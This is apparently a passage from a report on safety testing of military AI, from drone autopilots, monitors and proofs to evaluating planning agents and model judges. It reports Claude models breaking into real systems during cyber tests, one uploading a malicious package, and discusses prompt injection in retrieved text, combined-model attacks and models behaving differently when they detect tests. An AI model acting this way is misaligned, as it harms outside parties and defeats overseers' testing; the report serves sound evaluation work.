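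The autopilot on its own is in category 1. The camera is harder to place, but a cautious engineer would put it in category 2, which makes its index 1. Whitford (2015), in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, notes that category 4 ("influential") covers only information whose misuse would have marginal or negligible consequences. The camera only advises an operator, but its flag could contribute to a strike on a bus, so it doesn't fit that category. Category 3 calls for several independent safeguards on information of that kind, and the camera has only one operator looking at the same picture.

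For ordinary code, Whitford starts from the ways a function can fail, such as operating too early, too late or without being requested. Engineers look for where in the design and code each failure could arise, then write tests that try to cause the failure and to show that the safeguard doesn't work. A software safety guide, *JS-SSA-IG Rev. B* (2018), adds steps for mapping each safety function to the software design and tagging the requirements that contribute to that function.

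The rule that sends the drone home at 20 per cent battery can be traced to one comparison in one module, which an engineer can test directly, including with a broken battery sensor. A requirement never to flag a bus as a troop carrier can't be traced to any specific piece of code. Reviewers can check the code that multiplies pixels by parameters, but that code would be the same, and just as correct, in a model that flags every bus.

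In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude that full rigour at index 1 is probably impossible for a learned function. Until better analysis exists, they recommend giving the function less control, ideally by designing the system so that the function falls in category 3.

That is good advice, but the table shows that adding one independent safeguard to the autopilot isn't enough to benefit from it. The safeguard moves the autopilot from category 1 to category 2, where a catastrophic hazard still gives index 1. In category 3 the index becomes 2, which removes the code analysis but keeps the design analysis. Engineers can easily describe a network's layers and training method, but they still can't show from that description that the network will avoid a helicopter.

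### A revision that has not arrived

The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. Its cover letter called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix for AI, but the matrix was unfinished.

The Pentagon amended the 2012 standard on 27 September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, which added civilian harm to the standard's concerns and made some minor edits, but did not address AI. A working group had also looked for an outside standard to replace it. The group identified 31 candidates and found one that looked viable, but rejected it for reasons that included limited guidance on hazard analysis and the lack of a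 mandatory risk matrix.

DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group was still considering whether to revise, cancel or partly replace the standard, and any revision would come in increments. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended version as current. Individual services have issued their own advice, such as the U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), which covers how to adapt airworthiness certification.

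### Substitutes for reading the code

One proposal is to move the rigour from the code to the data and training. Green describes 14 tasks that Nagy developed for the Navy, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. A programme chooses which tasks to carry out according to the confidence required. Green also reports proposals for hazard analysis of the data, in which engineers ask how each fault in a dataset could lead to a mishap.

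Reviewers of the camera's training data might find that labellers had marked 200 of 10,000 bus images as military trucks. Correcting those labels removes a known cause of dangerous errors, which no test score would have revealed so directly. But a clean dataset doesn't determine what the model learns from it, whereas code reviewers at least examine the instructions that the computer will follow. Rigour in training therefore helps prevent faults, but it is weaker evidence than code analysis that none remain.

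AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, organises this work into six stages. Engineers define the learned component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it. At each stage they record the evidence and explain why it supports the next claim, which produces part of an assurance case. If the system must not report a bus as a troop carrier from 1,000 metres, the team would limit how often the model may mistake buses for troop carriers at the corresponding image size, then require enough suitable pictures of buses.

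Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) exposes gaps that a single test score would hide, such as a safety requirement with no matching data. It replaces tracing requirements to code with an argument whose links people have to judge. It sets no universal pass mark. It was written for models that are trained before deployment, so it is not enough on its own for a model that keeps learning in the field.

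System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes a different approach and leaves the inside of the model alone. It treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts agree which losses matter, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

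| Type of unsafe action | Example for the autopilot |
|---|---|
| Missing | It does not climb when there is a ridge ahead |
| Given when it should not be | It climbs into the path of a helicopter |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It hands control to the operator before the radio link is working |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops climbing before it has cleared the ridge |

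STPA transfers well because analysts need to know what the autopilot can command but not how it decides. They can also use it to identify possible accidents in which nothing breaks, such as a handover in which the operator and the autopilot each expect the other to be flying.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. A team applied STPA after the aircraft had completed the mandatory safety and airworthiness processes but before its flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against leaving the flight envelope, some ambiguous handovers between person and machine, and a manoeuvre that was meant to make a handover safe but might itself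 have been unsafe.

A fresh team using another method might also have found some of the fifty problems, and the guidebook reports no such comparison. The kinds of problem are better evidence for the method than the count, because several arose from the interaction between the person and the machine, which a review of separate components would easily miss.

In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel shows how the Army's aviation safety office fits System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) into the MIL-STD-882E process, but calls such analysis "not a complete solution". The results depend on the team doing the analysis, and they don't include probabilities. STPA can show that climbing at the wrong moment would be catastrophic, but someone still has to find out how often the autopilot does it.

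### Three million flights

By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a mishap takes about three million independent flights without one. Ten drones making one-hour flights around the clock would need 34 years to complete them, and testers would have to start again if the autopilot were retrained.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the general problem of demonstrating very low failure rates by testing. Airliner designers aim for catastrophic failure rates of around one in a billion hours, which would take about 340,000 years to demonstrate on a single test system. The paper also considers two ways to avoid such long tests. Reliability growth models don't shorten the test enough. Voting among several independently written programs would help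 if they failed independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence takes as much testing as proving the original claim.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test lets an engineer predict. Suppose testers treat every failure rate *λ* as equally likely beforehand, and then see *T* hours without a failure. The chance of another *t* hours without one is:

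∫ *T* *e*^(−*λT*) × *e*^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running another thousand hours without failure, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million.

The main reply is that engineers seldom start from ignorance. They may have a simple design, a proof of its logic or years of experience with a similar part. Suppose that before any flights they have a justified belief *q* that a part contains no dangerous fault. After *n* clean flights, its chance of failing on the next one, averaged over their remaining uncertainty, is at most about:

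(1 − *q*) / *q* × 1 / (*e* × *n*)

The last factor comes from the worst-case failure rate, which is about 1/*n*. A faulty part that fails more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails much less often adds little risk. With *q* at 90 per cent, about 41,000 failure-free flights bring the average risk down to one in a million. This is a somewhat different claim from 95 per cent confidence in a limit, but it requires far fewer flights.

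Littlewood and Strigini knew that strong prior beliefs would help, but doubted that anyone could justify strong enough ones for complex software. Their objection is harder to answer for a learned autopilot. Nobody can be 90 per cent sure that a network with millions of parameters has no dangerous fault, particularly if earlier versions had several. That much confidence may be modest for two hundred lines of ordinary code that compare height with a limit.

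Testers can also save flights by concentrating on dangerous situations. If the drone meets another aircraft on one flight in a thousand and can collide only during such a meeting, a limit of one collision per million flights allows one per thousand meetings. Showing that the drone meets this limit takes 2,995 meetings without a collision, which testers can stage in a simulator or on a range with a remotely piloted target. The calculation depends on knowing how often meetings occur and on staging them as they happen in the field. It also leaves out any hazard the testers didn't think to stage.

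SERC (2026) urges testers to search for conditions that disprove a safety assumption. To test a claim that an autopilot always stays 100 metres from other aircraft, for example, a search program might vary the sun's angle, the closing speed and the other aircraft's colour, and keep whichever changes bring the two aircraft closest together. One collision in a realistic simulation would refute the claim. If the search finds no violation, testers have learned much less, because they don't know how many of the possible conditions it covered.

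### Monitor, switch and backup

Runtime assurance makes use of the difference between a complex part that nobody can vouch for and a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A trusted monitor watches the learned component and takes control away before it can do harm. On the drone it could work like this:

1. The learned autopilot proposes a command, such as a descent.
2. The monitor uses height, speed and a map to work out whether the backup could still recover if the drone obeyed until the next check.
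3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the switch gives control to the backup.
4. The backup, an ordinary program, levels the drone and climbs to a safe height.
5. The autopilot gets control back only once the drone is well inside its limits, so that control doesn't flick back and forth.

The switch has to act while there is still room to recover. Let *v* be the fastest descent the drone could reach before the next check, *c* the time between checks, *d* the delay before the backup takes effect, *a* the acceleration it can apply, and *e* the possible error in measured height. The margin above the minimum height must be at least:

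*v*(*c* + *d*) + *v*² / 2*a* + *e*

The margin is 21 metres at a speed of 10 metres a second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres. At 20 metres a second, it rises to 57 metres. A larger margin is safer but may keep the drone too high to see under trees, so testers should count how often the backup interrupts a mission that was going well.

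Engineers have to show that the sensors are accurate enough, that the switch leaves enough room, and that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over. They no longer have to show that the autopilot never makes a dangerous descent. The handover must also be safe, as the 2023 case study found, and the autopilot must be unable to block the monitor, for example by using up a shared processor. Apart from the autopilot, these parts are ordinary software and hardware, so code analysis works on them again.

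Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) supplies a way to combine the evidence. A mishap requires a dangerous command from the autopilot and a fault in the protection. If the first has a probability of *A* per flight, and engineers give a probability of *B* that the protection contains any dangerous fault at all, then:

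risk per flight ≤ *A* × *B*

If the figures for the autopilot and the protection are both one in a thousand, the risk is one in a million. Testers can show the autopilot's figure with 2,995 flights without a dangerous command. The protection's figure is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should be one in a thousand or one in twenty.

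The argument fails if the monitor receives wrong information. Suppose the autopilot and the monitor both rely on the camera to detect power cables. If the camera can't resolve a cable, neither will detect it, and the monitor will approve the descent even if it is programmed perfectly. The monitor needs a different source, such as radar or a surveyed map, and testers should look for conditions that cause both sources to fail at once.

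Runtime assurance also needs a safe action to switch to. A drone over open country can climb and circle, but one with a failing motor above a crowded market may have no safe option, so runtime assurance has to keep it away from the market in the first place. On a contested battlefield, climbing may expose the drone to enemy fire.

Some hazards have no simple boundary for a monitor to check. A monitor can compare height with a fixed minimum, but no short program can tell whether an object that a model labels a truck is really a bus. A second learned model could check the first, but it would need the same evidence as the model it checks. The Department of Defense's guidebook blurs the distinction between deterministic and learned monitors. It describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" and then suggests that machine learning may help to detect anomalies. A learned anomaly detector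 can usefully raise additional alarms, as long as the safety claim doesn't depend on it.

The guidebook also warns that defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. A boundary based on height alone is easy to define and check, but one that also covers speed, bank angle, wind, fuel and three other aircraft requires a much larger calculation. As more variables are added, the monitor becomes as hard to verify as the autopilot.

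### Learned pilots in flight

In the best-known flight tests of learned control, safety pilots on board monitored the software and served as its backup. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the US Air Force made 21 flights with learned software controlling the X-62A, a modified F-16, including close-range dogfights against a crewed F-16. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

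In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter three times with a safety pilot. Centaur manoeuvred for long-range combat and told the pilot when to fire, and in the third flight its opponent was a real aircraft. In October 2025, Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, made its first flight for the US Air Force. Anduril said the aircraft followed its flight plan without a person working the controls, though such autonomous flight does not require machine learning.

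These flights show that learned software can control a fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. Even if one unchanged version had made all 21 X-62A flights without a dangerous command, that record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 13 per cent per flight. Three such flights would rule out only rates above 63 per cent. The safety pilots also can't count as evidence that an uncrewed version would be safe, because it would need a backup that works without them.

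### Proofs about networks

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampled tests. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find an input that violates it.

The simplest method uses the range of each input to calculate the range of possible outputs, unit by unit through the network. Suppose a unit in the autopilot calculates 2*x* − 3*y* + 1, where *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible result is 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. If a result above 1 means "climb", the engineer has proved that the unit will output "climb" for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

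Over many layers the ranges become too wide to be useful. If two units both output *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but a method that treats the outputs as independent allows anything from −1 to 1. Better tools track how outputs are related or split the range into smaller pieces, but both approaches take more computing time.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The 45 networks each had 300 units and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. With so few inputs, a proof can cover a meaningful part of the operating envelope. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, included an image network with about 138 million parameters. At that size, the properties concerned tiny changes to particular pictures, often to only a few pixels.

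Engineers can prove broad statements about small control networks with few inputs, but only narrow ones about large image networks. For example, they might prove that changing each pixel in one picture of a truck by up to two brightness levels will not stop the network from flagging the truck. That proof would not cover a passing cloud, which can change thousands of pixels by 50 levels, or a picture of another truck.

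More computing power will extend these proofs, but a proof still needs a property that can be stated mathematically. "Climb if the ridge is closer than 200 metres" can be stated that way, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every picture that contains a bus. Nobody can therefore formally state, let alone prove, that the camera recognises them all. For this drone, formal verification is most useful on the monitor, the switch and the backup, where it could justify a high prior belief that they contain no dangerous fault.

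### Keeping the test itself safe

Testers have to fly a drone before they know whether it is safe. They usually start in simulation, move to low and slow flights over an empty range, and widen the limits as results come in. This step-by-step approach carries over, but a learned autopilot that behaves well at 30 and 50 metres may still behave unexpectedly at 40. The range's protections must therefore cover any manoeuvre the aircraft can make.

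The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) gives American test ranges shared criteria for uncrewed aircraft. A common protection is a flight termination system, a separate device that cuts the engine if the drone leaves its area. The drone then falls, taking about 14 seconds to reach the ground from 1,000 metres, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 30 metres a second and the device took three seconds to act, it would land about 520 metres further on, so people must be well beyond that distance. NASA (2020) terminated two small drones in flight to improve its predictions of where they would fall. Predicting the fall needs no new method for a learned autopilot, because gravity acts on the drone in the same way whatever was steering it.

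Range limits also restrict what testers can learn. DOT&E lists range safety, security, cost and logistics as constraints on live testing. A test range has few of the buses, helicopters and pedestrians that the drone most needs to avoid. Testers can use dummies and remotely controlled vehicles, but some of the evidence will have to come from simulation.

CNAS recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon broaden its test-safety policies to reflect the different risk to life when an aircraft has nobody on board. The 882E matrix already allows for some of that difference. If a crash is likely sometime in an aircraft's life, the risk is high with a pilot aboard, but only medium for a $200,000 drone over an empty range. Programmes could accept more such crashes, and would learn faster if they did. The case for accepting crashes is much weaker when the drone is armed, shares airspace with crewed aircraft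 or operates near soldiers.

By contrast, the Department of Defense's guidebook warns against a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers deal with safety problems only after they occur, and against an impatient culture that produces fragile fixes. Both positions are reasonable if a programme sets the acceptable losses beforehand. Losing five drones may be acceptable for the data gained if the crash area is empty and somebody investigates each wreck.

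Soldiers need a document called a safety release to use unproven equipment in trials, and pressure to issue these releases quickly is growing. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, describes how the Army's test command provided them faster for experiments such as Project Flytrap in Germany in November 2025. A quick release can still be sound if it permits use only under a narrow set of conditions. For the drone, it might allow flights only below 100 metres, in daylight and with soldiers under cover, and expire at the next model update.

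Software tests also need boundaries. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

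The order of preference for controlling hazards also applies here. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is a procedure, the weakest kind of protection, and in these cases the statement was false. Removing every physical and wireless route to outside networks eliminates the hazard. If a test needs some connection, a separate device can block connections to all but a short list of addresses, and testers can check the block before the trial with an ordinary program that tries to reach other addresses.

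## Language models and agents: where the test assumptions weaken most

Testers can limit the harm a language model does during a test by blocking its network connection, but they still have to judge its work. They could check the drone's camera against an answer key, because every image either contained a vehicle or didn't. Staff work has no answer key, and armed forces already use language models to produce it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes such models.

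### From a flag to a plan

A brigade staff might ask a language model for a plan to resupply two battalions. The answer would run to several pages, and thousands of different plans might work. Testers can't score the model by comparing its text with a stored answer, because two good plans may have hardly a sentence in common and a single wrong grid reference may turn a good plan into a disastrous one. Recall and false-alarm rate also have no direct equivalent for this task.

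An agent is harder to test. In an agent, ordinary software connects a language model to tools and a memory, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. The resupply agent might query a fuel database, look up bridge limits, have another agent calculate the loads, revise its plan and keep notes for tomorrow. Each step's result feeds into the next. Testers have to judge the sequence of actions as well as the plan, because an agent could produce a good plan after opening files it had no permission to read.

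An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports that the same Claude model scored 64 out of 100 on business tasks with one company's agent software and 53 with another's. Testers can therefore learn little about a contractor's agent by testing only the model inside it.

### Eight assumptions

For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, extracted 240 test practices and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test underlying these practices, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

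| Assumption | What it lets testers do |
|---|---|
| Possible behaviour falls into classes | Try one case to represent many |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | Control the test conditions |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Certify one configuration |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Calculate confidence from the number of trials |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Decide when to retest |
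| The objective stays fixed | Judge results against it |
| Tested parts behave the same way when combined | Build on component tests |
| An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Count the operator as a safeguard |

In one of their examples, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who treated them as one class of behaviour and tried only one case might pick the harmless one and miss the other.

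Inputs are hard to control because the agent chooses what to look up. If testers change the weather in a scenario, the agent may also consult different databases, and either change could lead to a worse plan. The text it retrieves may also contain an enemy's hidden instructions. A changing set of tools is easier to deal with, since a programme can freeze the set and retest whenever it adds a tool.

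An agent's memory undermines the assumption that test evidence stays valid. Suppose a convoy is late on Monday, and the resupply agent infers that a bridge is closed and writes this in its notes. By Thursday it may treat the guess as an observation. Nobody has installed a new version, so nothing triggers a retest, and a drift monitor that checks only incoming data won't detect the problem.

A change in an agent's objective can be equally hard to detect. If the agent starts supplying one battalion ahead of the other, the plan looks the same whether the agent is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent. Testers can distinguish these explanations by running the scenario with and without the new intelligence. If the agent changes its priorities in both runs, the intelligence did not cause the change.

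Combining agents creates faults that no single agent has. Separate agents might produce supply, strike and reconnaissance plans that are each sound but put the brigade in different places at noon. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, compared with less than 3 per cent when they attacked either model alone.

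Supervision weakens as the volume of recommendations grows. If an officer approves nearly all of them, the agent may be very good, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Testers can't tell which from the approval rate alone, so they need to insert faults and check whether the officer catches them, as they did with the drone's operators.

The study draws on public documents, mostly American, British or from NATO, so classified programmes may already have better methods. Its interviewees were chosen through personal contacts. The weaknesses were inferred from descriptions of agents and test methods, and no tests were run to confirm them. The study identifies supervision as a problem but doesn't assess how well existing methods could deal with it, even though many programmes rely on supervision more than on any other safeguard.

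A brigade staff of human officers also violates most of these assumptions. Officers remember things, consult sources nobody listed and reinterpret their orders, yet armies evaluate them through exercises and limit their authority. This suggests that agents are testable too, but armies have less experience of how agents fail, and a fault in one model can appear on the same day in every headquarters that uses it. A programme can restore some assumptions by giving up capability, for example by wiping the agent's memory after each mission.

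### Scoring a plan without an answer key

Expert review is the obvious substitute for an answer key, but experts disagree with one another. Freeman, Robert and Wojton recommend in *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (2025) that experts review and score a generative model's responses as part of the test.

Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, measured how much. Planning experts wrote ten crisis scenarios, each with ten to twelve staff documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting mission analysis, the brief in which a staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. Four qualified planners then graded a sample of the same items. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale called kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

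kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement, a kappa of 0.42 means that two planners agree on about 71 per cent of items. An acceptance criterion that depends on a difference of a few points between two plans would therefore need several graders, because otherwise the result would partly depend on who did the grading.

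The best of 20 language models got 62 per cent of the items right. Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a document stated the answer outright, but only 33 per cent when they had to infer it. About six in ten of the missed requirements were omissions, which a tester looking only for false statements would overlook. The benchmark has no briefs written by human staffs, so it can't show whether the models did better or worse than officers would. One model's content filter cut off nine briefs, including every brief on one crisis. Cameras don't produce such refusals, so a test plan for language models needs a rule for scoring them.

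Every brief also contained three to five mistakes from a list of specific errors, about two of them critical. A high average score shouldn't compensate for those, so testers need separate rules that a plan must never break. Ordinary software can check some of these rules, such as whether any truck exceeds a bridge's weight limit, but others require judgement. For example, *WARBENCH* (2026) turns the legal principle of proportionality into an expert-written checklist, which a language model applies to proposed military actions.

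Agreement on such rules can look better than it is, because violations are rare. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a test built on research proposals, reports that a model and human reviewers agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a suggestion relied on unsupported assumptions. Most suggestions did not, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. Testers should separately report the share of expert-identified violations that the automated check also finds.

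A program can check the sequence of actions in the agent's log. For example, it can verify that the resupply agent looked up the bridge limit before choosing the route, and that an officer approved the order before the agent sent it. The results of such checks can be wrong if the rules behind them are wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) dropped 24 of 50 airline tasks from a well-known customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

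Language models can also judge sequences, but less dependably. Richard and colleagues report that in the first such benchmark with expert labels, no model judged well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Testers should therefore base their verdicts on what the tools recorded and use the agent's explanation only to guide investigation.

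### How far to trust a model as judge

Programmes will want model judges anyway, because experts can't read thousands of plans. The evidence for them varies widely with the judge and the question. In the mission-analysis test, adding a model judge to the four planners left agreement almost unchanged, at 0.41, an encouraging result but from only 190 graded items. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests web programming, three model judges agreed with human reviewers on about 85 per cent of steps and a fourth on 36 per cent.

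Language models seem to grade less well when asked broad questions than narrow ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on marking a Polish legal examination. An expert committee's marks for a strong script and a weak one differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's highest and lowest marks differed by only 5.

A model acting as judge may also give different rulings on the same case. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this on 378 player actions with methods borrowed from wargame umpires, holding the dice rolls fixed. When a model could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, running it again changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes. When it set the difficulty freely, 14 to 16 per cent changed. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because the reversals mostly cancelled out.

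Epstein measured stability, but a stable judge can be consistently wrong. Testers of the resupply agent could sensibly ask the model judge narrow questions, run it twice on each plan, and send experts every plan on which its verdicts differ, plus a random sample of the rest. Experts should also read every plan that comes close to breaking a critical rule.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose the resupply agent takes 50 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and any error ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct plan is:

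0.99^50 = 0.605, or about 61 per cent

To have a 95 per cent chance of completing a 50-step task, an agent would have to succeed at each step about 99.9 per cent of the time. An error rate that users would tolerate in a single answer can therefore be unacceptable in an agent.

The steps are not independent, however, and the true figure could be higher or lower:

| How the steps behave | Chance of a correct plan |
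|---|---|
| Independent, 99% success at each | 61% |
| The same, but the agent finds and repairs half its errors | 78% |
| One task in ten is hard, with 90% success per step, and the others never fail | 90% |
| Success per step falls to 98% after step 25, as old results accumulate | 47% |

In the third row, steps still succeed 99 per cent of the time on average, but the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Multiplying single-step scores is therefore a poor way to predict a mission's result. Step scores are more useful for finding where a failed mission went wrong.

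*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, shows how early differences between runs grow. In one run of an expense task, an agent stalled in the accounting program. In another, the same model finished the accounts, recorded both expenses and created the follow-up tasks, failing at only one stage. Runs had more opportunities to diverge when a task contained more decisions.

### What repeated runs can measure

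*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on each of 107 operations-research tasks, which involve mathematical planning of the kind used for schedules and supply routes. The agent succeeded in 27 per cent of runs. It solved 44 per cent of the tasks at least once and 13 per cent all three times. If every task had carried the same 27 per cent chance of success, those figures would have been 61 and 2 per cent, so much of the variation came from differences between tasks. But the agent also failed at least once on 33 of the 47 tasks it solved, so a demonstration of a single success on one of those 33 would have been misleading.

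Rabanser and colleagues propose a consistency score for each task, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, 0 if half succeed, and 0.36 if four in five succeed. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so testers must report the success rate alongside the score. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in different orders. Many were also sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

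*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three causes of variation between runs: randomness in the model or its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and changes of strategy. Testers can check for ambiguity by having an officer clarify the order and then repeating the runs. If the results vary much less, the staff needs to write clearer orders.

Extra runs on one scenario don't replace extra scenarios. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the variance of an agent's scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With *n* scenarios and *r* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is:

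√(0.143/*n* + 0.040/*nr*)

With 20 scenarios run ten times each, the uncertainty in the average success rate is 8.6 percentage points. With 200 scenarios run once each, also 200 runs in total, it is 3.0 points. Testers who want to estimate the average success rate should therefore spread their runs across many scenarios and repeat only as many scenarios as they need to measure consistency.

Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for a set of 500 programming tasks, in which detecting a gain of two percentage points took about nine runs of the whole set and detecting a gain of one point took about 36. Checking a contractor's claim that an update made the agent one point better may therefore cost more than it is worth.

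### Claims narrow enough to test

Richard and colleagues conclude that public test methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for planning". They think that as methods mature, they could support four narrower kinds of claim. Some of the four are much more practical than others.

**Enforced limits** are the most practical. A program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks forbidden actions, much as the drone's monitor blocked a dangerous descent. Testers can check the program's code as they would check the monitor's. The main weakness is that the rules can leave gaps. If an officer must approve any move of more than 20 trucks, the agent could move 15 trucks twice without approval. Testers should look for such combinations, and the 20-truck threshold should apply to the daily total. No program can enforce "follow the commander's intent" until someone turns it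 into conditions a computer can check.

Testers can also measure run-to-run variation now, if they can restore the same data, tools and memory before every run. They should start some runs with an empty memory and others with a month of real notes, because a unit will mostly use the agent with notes already in memory. These runs show how much the agent's plans vary but don't measure whether the plans are good.

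Testers can check an agent's actions against a correct sequence when someone can state the rule and the log records the relevant events, as with "Check the bridge before choosing the route." Experts or a model judge have to assess instructions that don't meet these conditions, such as "Give the unconfirmed report its proper weight."

A bounded mission is easy to define but hard to cover with tests. The claim might be that the agent drafts plans for one brigade, up to three days ahead, from four named databases. Access controls can enforce most of those limits, but the situations that could arise within them are hard to list. Makers of automated cars can list roads, speeds and weather, but a planning agent also faces an enemy who tries to create situations nobody listed. Ten scenarios without a serious failure, as many as the mission-analysis test contains, would rule out only failure rates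 above 26 per cent. A programme would need hundreds of scenarios, and experts would have to write or check each one.

### When the model recognises the test

All of this evidence comes from tests, and language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from both. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9 per cent of records from conventional tests as tests, but mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style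 questions.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before, and another in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

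If an agent may behave differently when it detects a test, clean test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a serious violation, which would normally rule out a violation rate above 0.1 per cent. If it classified 99 per cent of those runs as tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it classifies a task as real. Thirty clean runs rule out only rates above about 10 per cent. Testers can use the 0.1 per cent figure only if they have evidence that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test.

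Testers can collect some evidence of whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test by running the same scenario with and without signs of one. Exercise orders often contain exercise markings or invented countries, which are easy to remove in a closed simulation. Testers should also check whether the model mistakes real systems for simulated ones, as Claude models did in the cyber tests.

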